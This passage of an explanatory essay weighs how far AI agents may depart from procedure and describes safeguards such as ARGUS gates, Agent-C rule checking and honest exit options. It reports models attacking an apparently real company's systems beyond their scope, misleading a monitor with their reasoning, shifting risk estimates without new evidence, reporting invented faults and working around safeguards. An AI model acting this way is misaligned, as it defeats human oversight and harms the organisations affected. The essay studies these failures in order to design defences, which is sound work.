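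The research model's incident also happened partly because the model had no clear way to quit. Anthropic reran the incident with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. When the reruns started later, as the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. The same model could look reckless or sensible depending on whether and when it learned that it could quit.

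### Where agents differ from human operators

Skilled workers have tacit expertise, knowledge gained from practice that no procedure records. An agent may know a great deal about nuclear reactors in general but nothing about an unusual valve at one plant. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested could solve. But Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. These limits weaken the case for trusting an agent's departures from procedure. The procedure is still incomplete, though, and may be more so for an agent than for a person, because people who write rules for other people leave a lot to common sense.

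Fear of blame can keep people following a bad procedure, but an agent has no job to lose. Training that rewarded finished tasks may instead push it to continue when it should stop. By the earlier formula for the double bind, if attacking a real company is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the agent should stop once the probability that the company is real passes 1%. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability, its answer was 5%. After they asked why it was proceeding, its estimate fell to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence. The new estimate was much closer to a level that would justify continuing.

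Being observed may still affect how agents answer. Airlines promise pilots that auditors' observations won't lead to punishment. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small, so it is only a weak reason to expect confidential reporting to work for agents.

Professional norms are another difference. Good nurses and pilots are expected to ask whether they are allowed to do something without being prompted. Opus 4.7 raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns, although when researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. We therefore can't assume that it has the self-restraint that makes it safer to give professionals discretion.

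An agent without memory between tasks can't pass a bad habit to its next session the way a crew can, which limits drift unless training or supervisors carry the habit forward. It also can't learn from a near miss in an earlier session. But habits can form quickly within a session. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

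Mistakes are harder to contain when the agents are identical copies of one model. All four Opus 4.7 runs picked the same wrong company, whereas a human team might have included someone who knew the firm. Copies don't always act alike. In the British test, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in only a minority of runs. But using one model to check another doesn't guarantee independent judgement. When one of Anthropic's AI monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When it couldn't read the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

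Agents are also much easier to study because they can be copied. After a single run, the research model would have seemed to back off reliably from real companies, and only reruns showed that it doesn't. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945<sup>10</sup>, or about 43%. The model might continue much longer if the blocks aren't independent.

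Speed mainly causes problems for the people supervising. Woods's slides list an aviation finding that misbehaving automation can speed up events and leave a crew less time to diagnose them. The agent itself is often under less time pressure than a pilot and can usually pause without causing an accident, so stopping is a better option for an agent than for a pilot. But more time to think doesn't guarantee a better decision. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating about whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion, which it reached again in 75% of reruns.

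AI agents are exposed to hidden instructions, which is a reason to limit them more tightly than human operators. Con artists can deceive people too, but studies of nurses and pilots did not have to account for an attacker who could plant orders in anything the operator reads.

Designers can retrain an agent. Anthropic had early versions of practice tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained on more such tasks had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

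Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because of training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

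Developers can retrain an AI agent in a way that no hospital can retrain its nurses. Retraining makes good behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Wiener drew this distinction between building a preference into a learning machine and building in a constraint. The British institute AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Which findings carry over

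Findings about procedures transfer well. Rules written in advance miss some situations, whether a person or an agent follows them. A required step can also be completed without providing the protection it was meant to provide, as when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband or an agent changes a file after it is scanned and then uploads it. Both people and agents use workarounds when a route is blocked, and experiments on agents now support this independently of the human studies. Findings about approval fatigue apply directly, because humans approve the agent's actions.

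Findings that depend on how human operators learn or respond to pressure, such as normalization of deviance and the double bind, carry over only weakly to AI agents. An agent may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training may push it towards finishing the task rather than following the procedure.

Human success rates don't carry over to AI agents. Auditors judged that pilots mismanaged only about a fifth of their deliberate departures from procedure, but that figure reflects pilots' training, experience and stake in landing safely. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) noted that researchers had no consistent benchmark for comparing how well people and language models keep cooperating under disruption. How much an agent is allowed to improvise has to depend on its own record in comparable situations, including how often it stops when it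 should.

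## How can an agent keep room to adapt and stay safe?

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can still have some freedom to improvise if those mistakes don't take effect. Designers can check its actions at the point where they would do harm and also make it less likely to attempt harmful ones.

### Checking the effect instead of the route

Ma and colleagues built ARGUS so that an agent could change its plan without losing the protections its task requires. An obligation manager uses the earlier formula to work out which obligations are outstanding, based on a policy that the agent can't edit. For an upload, evidence from a scan applies to only one user, one file, one version of its contents and one destination. For an edit, ARGUS looks for an exact copy of the original file, whichever program made it. If the scanner fails after somebody has authorized the upload, the authorization still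 counts and only the scan remains outstanding.

A plan validator lets the agent test a new plan on copies of the files. It accepts a plan that backs up a file before editing it and rejects one that edits first. Test results don't count as evidence for real actions, so an agent can't use a simulated scan to justify a real upload. If a plan passes, the agent gets a code that lets it run the plan once.

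A file or permission may change between the trial and the real action, so an enforcement controller checks the conditions again just before each real action, even if the action belongs to an approved plan. If a step fails, the controller stops the remaining steps and reports what the agent has already done.

Ma and colleagues tested four models in 864 runs. A third of the runs had no safeguard, a third had a gate that blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and a third had the same gate with guidance on how to recover. Agents lost the required protection in 97 of the 288 runs without a safeguard and in none of the 576 runs with the gate. The result with the gate mainly confirms that the software worked as designed, because a gate on every route should block every action it was built to block.

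The number of tasks the agents still finished when the protective service failed is more informative. Without a safeguard, DeepSeek V4 Pro used a workaround in almost half of these runs. With blocking alone, it finished nearly every task safely, so it could find the legitimate route once the workaround was blocked. GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, though this gain could be due to chance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 with blocking alone to all 35 with guidance, and Qwen Plus gained less. The plan validator seems to have contributed little, since it approved only 23 plans.

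Checking permission immediately before each action was essential in tests of ARGUS. The original version relied on the permission an agent had when its session began. In scripted tests where that permission later expired, changed or became impossible to confirm, it stopped none of 112 outdated actions. A version that checked again before each action stopped all 112, and still let the agent recover in every test where its permission remained valid. But this stricter checking also cancelled an earlier approval in a payment test when a fee rose from 20 to 21, although the new fee was within the allowed limit. If a person has to approve each such change, approval fatigue could return.

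Like any limit on effects, ARGUS works only for conditions that software can test, and software can't easily test whether sending the file is a good idea.

### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C as a way to guarantee that agents follow rules about which action must come before or after another. For example, before a shop's customer-service agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C adds each proposed tool call to a record of the session and uses a logic solver to check whether the record still satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to generate a different call. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message listing possible reasons.

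These rules leave an agent more freedom than a fixed workflow because they constrain only certain actions. They can also require later actions, such as closing a file after opening it, which a check made only before an action would miss.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, every model obeyed the rules in every conversation. The table shows how often the models obeyed the rules without Agent-C, and how often they finished the task within the rules.

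| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Finished within the rules without Agent-C | Finished within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

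The unrestricted agents got no credit for tasks they finished by breaking a rule, so we can't tell whether Agent-C raised the total number of finished tasks. But it clearly didn't stop the models from succeeding within the rules. In 17 shop conversations where a dishonest customer wanted something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C's checks made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower on ordinary tasks.

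Perfect compliance here means compliance with the rules as someone translated them into logic. The shop's policy lets the agent identify a customer either by email or by name and postal code, so an agent given only the email rule would turn away customers who gave their name and postal code instead. A translation can also be too loose. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but Kamath and colleagues' example rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. Without another check, this rule doesn't establish that the card belongs to the customer.

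ARGUS also depends on careful translation. But it accepts any valid evidence that a condition holds, so its designers don't have to name every tool that could provide it. Agent-C's refund rule is similar because it restricts where the money goes rather than the steps the agent takes.

### Useful refusals and an exit that works

In the ARGUS experiment, agents had the same recovery tools with either version of the gate, so the better results with guidance suggest that a refusal should specify what is missing and what the agent can do about it. For the upload task, a good refusal would include that no scan covers the current version of the report, that the authorization is still valid, and that the agent may use another approved scanner or stop.

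This may seem to conflict with the earlier finding that clearer error messages made little difference, but in that experiment nothing prevented the agent from going ahead without protection. Even digitally signed reports that the protection was missing had mixed results. When the agent had otherwise been told only that the status was unknown, these reports reduced how often DeepSeek Flash dropped the protection from 6 in 36 runs to none, but they didn't help GPT-4o mini. Information seems most useful once software blocks the unsafe option.

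If no safe route exists, the agent needs an honest way to quit. Designers should offer this option from the start, since Anthropic's research model quit much more reliably when it learned about it early. The option also has to work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise with a command that didn't work.

An easy exit may make an agent give up too soon, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did after temporary errors. Designers could require a few retries first, where retrying is safe. They could also ask the agent to list what it tried, and have software compare the list with the agent's tool-call log. This would expose invented faults like those the bank's agent reported.

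Someone also has to receive the task and be able to overcome the obstacle. In Havinga's study, water repair crews often did not expect the next crew to be able to do so.

An attacker could also learn from detailed refusals which condition to fake. ARGUS reduces this risk by getting its evidence from trusted software rather than from the agent's account. In its scripted tests, it never allowed an action based on forged evidence.

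### Temporary access that someone reviews

An agent may have a good reason to need access that its designers didn't plan for. They could grant extra access for a single action rather than give the agent broad permissions all the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this approach, called just-in-time provisioning. Before granting access, the system checks who delegated the task, whether the action is within its scope, whether the inputs and timing are acceptable, and where the request came from. The agent has to prove its identity to request access, but that proof alone doesn't give it permission to act.

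No widely used vocabulary exists yet for describing the task a person approved. Without one, a server may be able to confirm which agent sent a request but not whether the request fits the task.

Hospitals have long used a similar arrangement, often called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. In an emergency, a doctor or nurse can open a patient's record without the usual permission, and the system logs the access for later review.

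Reviews of these overrides often don't work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined logs from a hospital where staff used overrides so often that they were no longer really exceptions. The logs were too large, and most of the recorded reasons too vague, for anyone to check for misuse.

Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, found a similar problem at a hospital in Buenos Aires. Staff opened records about 20.5 million times in a year. The hospital's rules covered 85% of these, and for the other 3 million or so, staff had to choose or type a reason in a pop-up window. Spending one minute reviewing each reason would take about 30 full-time reviewers.

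Of about a million typed reasons, 52% were nonsense or had no clear meaning, and would have been useless to reviewers. Over time, staff typed fewer reasons, and Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had learned to choose "patient under my care" instead, because it took only two clicks. Nobody checked whether the patient was under the staff member's care.

A quick, focused review can change behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 medical staff who had opened records without permission or a work-related reason. About half received an email warning that night. Of those warned, 2% did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 40% of the others. The article calls the trial nonrandomized but also states that the hospital chose whom to warn at random, so it is unclear how comparable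 the groups were. One author worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These employees were snooping rather than responding to emergencies, so the study can't show that warnings would improve break-glass access.

An AI agent can write a fluent reason for every request, and Mythos 5's reasoning has already misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to whether a request fits the task and the state of the system than to the agent's explanation. A warning also won't deter an agent that has no memory of it, so the designers have to act on what the review finds. If an action can't be undone, reviewers have to check the request before the agent acts.

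### Deciding in advance what to drop

People under pressure drop some tasks, whether or not the procedure allows it. According to Dekker, the airline researcher Örjan Goteman noticed that pilots who were very busy or surprised dropped some tasks earlier than others. Goteman proposed "controlled shedding", in which an airline ranks the tasks and trains its pilots to drop the least important ones first.

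An agent could similarly rank what to give up. If the upload task runs into trouble, the agent might first drop the covering note, then miss the deadline, then leave the report where it is. It would never drop the scan or the authorization check. Some agents in Ma and colleagues' first study finished the task but wrongly gave up its protection.

The evidence for this remedy is thin. Goteman (2006), in *Airborne cognitive systems in search of an appropriate context*, found that pilots adapted the rule requiring them to call out changes in the autopilot's mode so they could balance it against other work. This supports the idea that people drop tasks even in a highly regulated cockpit, but it doesn't show that ranking the tasks makes flying safer. Goteman also found that pilots and air traffic controllers often simplified their work by reducing their choices, so skilled people don't always want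 more options.

A ranking is also a rule written in advance, so it may be wrong for a particular case. If the report warns of a dangerous fault in a product, missing the deadline could do more harm than leaving out almost anything else. Designers should therefore let a person change the order, and should use software to enforce the protections that nobody wants the agent to drop. A ranking that exists only in the agent's instructions could lose influence over a long session, as Gamage's ban on bullet points did in some models.

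### Learning from blocked requests

A blocked request may be an attack, a mistake by the agent, or a sign that the rule is wrong. Designers can't tell which by only counting blocks. In the second part of their review, Hale and Borys propose a framework for managing workplace rules that centres on monitoring and revision. The people who have to follow the rules help write them and regularly discuss them with their supervisors, who bring in technical, safety and legal experts. Hale and Borys offered the framework as an unproven approach for others to test in the field.

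Dekker gives similar advice but warns that informal methods tend to disappear from view after an accident. Investigators then blame the violations they find, and the organisation learns little about why people needed them.

Reviewing the reasons people give for access can help an organisation improve its rules. In the Buenos Aires hospital, many of the typed reasons came from nutrition staff, doctors handling referrals and billing staff. The rules had missed these ordinary uses, and the hospital added them for the next phase of the project. Rostad and Edsberg also found that the informative reasons in their log were a good starting point for better rules. *Experience-based access management* makes this a regular process, in which an organisation uses its access logs to find where the rules it enforces differ from those that professional and legal standards call for.

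When the gate refuses an agent's request, software can record the task, the missing condition and what the agent did next. Suppose the gate blocks 200 uploads in a month, and 150 of them involve reports that another approved scanner had already checked. The designers could accept evidence from that scanner and remove most of the blocks without weakening the protection.

However, a frequent request isn't necessarily legitimate, because an attacker could repeat it to make it look normal. Designers might also keep loosening the limit after each safe result, as NASA did. They can guard against both by asking whether the rule would still achieve its purpose after a change, and by also looking for rules to tighten.

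The log of blocked requests also omits workarounds that the rules don't catch, such as the nurses' copied barcodes. Designers have to check a sample of apparently successful tasks too, to see whether the protection was in place.

### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Training could make an agent less likely to attempt a harmful workaround by teaching it why safeguards exist, which the workers at Tokaimura did not adequately understand. An agent that knows a scan is meant to keep personal data from leaking is more likely to see that another scanner would work, and that a report needs a new scan if it changes.

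Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some training of this kind carries over to very different situations. When they trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

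The last result is a good argument against relying on examples of correct behaviour alone, because a model can learn the examples without learning what they have in common. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because some methods carried over well in one set of experiments, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. Together they suggest that designers should test whether a lesson carries over to their own setting. For the upload task, they could make the scanner fail and compare how often the model drops the protection before and after training.

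Training and enforcement also work better together. Suppose that an agent attempts an unprotected upload after 40% of faults, and that 5% of the possible routes have no check because the designers overlooked them. If the agent tries only one route, chosen at random, it succeeds after 2% of faults. If it tries up to three, its chance of finding an unchecked route is about 14%, so it succeeds after almost 6% of faults. Training the agent to make fewer first attempts, or to stop sooner when blocked, would therefore reduce the harm from gaps that nobody has noticed.

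### The upload task in three designs

The report-upload task could be designed in three ways, the last of which uses these remedies. In the first design, software makes the agent scan the report, check the authorization and upload it, in that order. In the second, the agent has the same instructions but can use any tool. In the third, the agent can also choose its tools, but a gate checks the scan and the authorization just before any upload. If the gate refuses the upload, the agent is told what is missing. The agent can also stop and hand over the task.

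| Situation | Fixed steps | Free choice of tools | Free choice with limits on effects and an honest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fails | Uploads a scanned report | May skip the scan | Uploads a scanned report |
| The scanner fails, but another approved one works | Halts | May use the other scanner or upload without a scan | Can use the other scanner and then upload |
| No scanner works | Halts | May upload without a scan | Can stop and report the missing scan |
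| The agent corrects a figure after the scan | Uploads a version that nobody scanned | May do the same | Has to scan the new version first |
| Somebody withdraws the authorization after the check | Uploads anyway | May upload anyway | Cannot upload, and can report why |
| The designers forgot to put a check on a second upload tool | Cannot use that tool | May use it without a scan | May use it without a scan |
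| The scanner misses some personal data | Uploads the data | Uploads the data | Uploads the data |

Ma and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o mini allow a rough comparison, although they cover file edits and database queries as well as uploads. Suppose the scanner fails in 50 out of 1,000 uploads, and a legitimate alternative exists each time. With fixed steps, the agent would upload none of the 50 reports. With a free choice of tools, it would upload about 29 without the protection. With the gate and guidance, it would upload about 32 safely and leave 18 unfinished, while DeepSeek Flash would upload all 50 safely.

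Fixed steps do better in only one row of the table, where the designers have overlooked an upload tool. The third design can get most of that advantage if its designers allow only a few tools that can send data out and put a check on each one. The agent can then have many more tools for reading, scanning and copying files inside the system, where it needs the most room to adapt.
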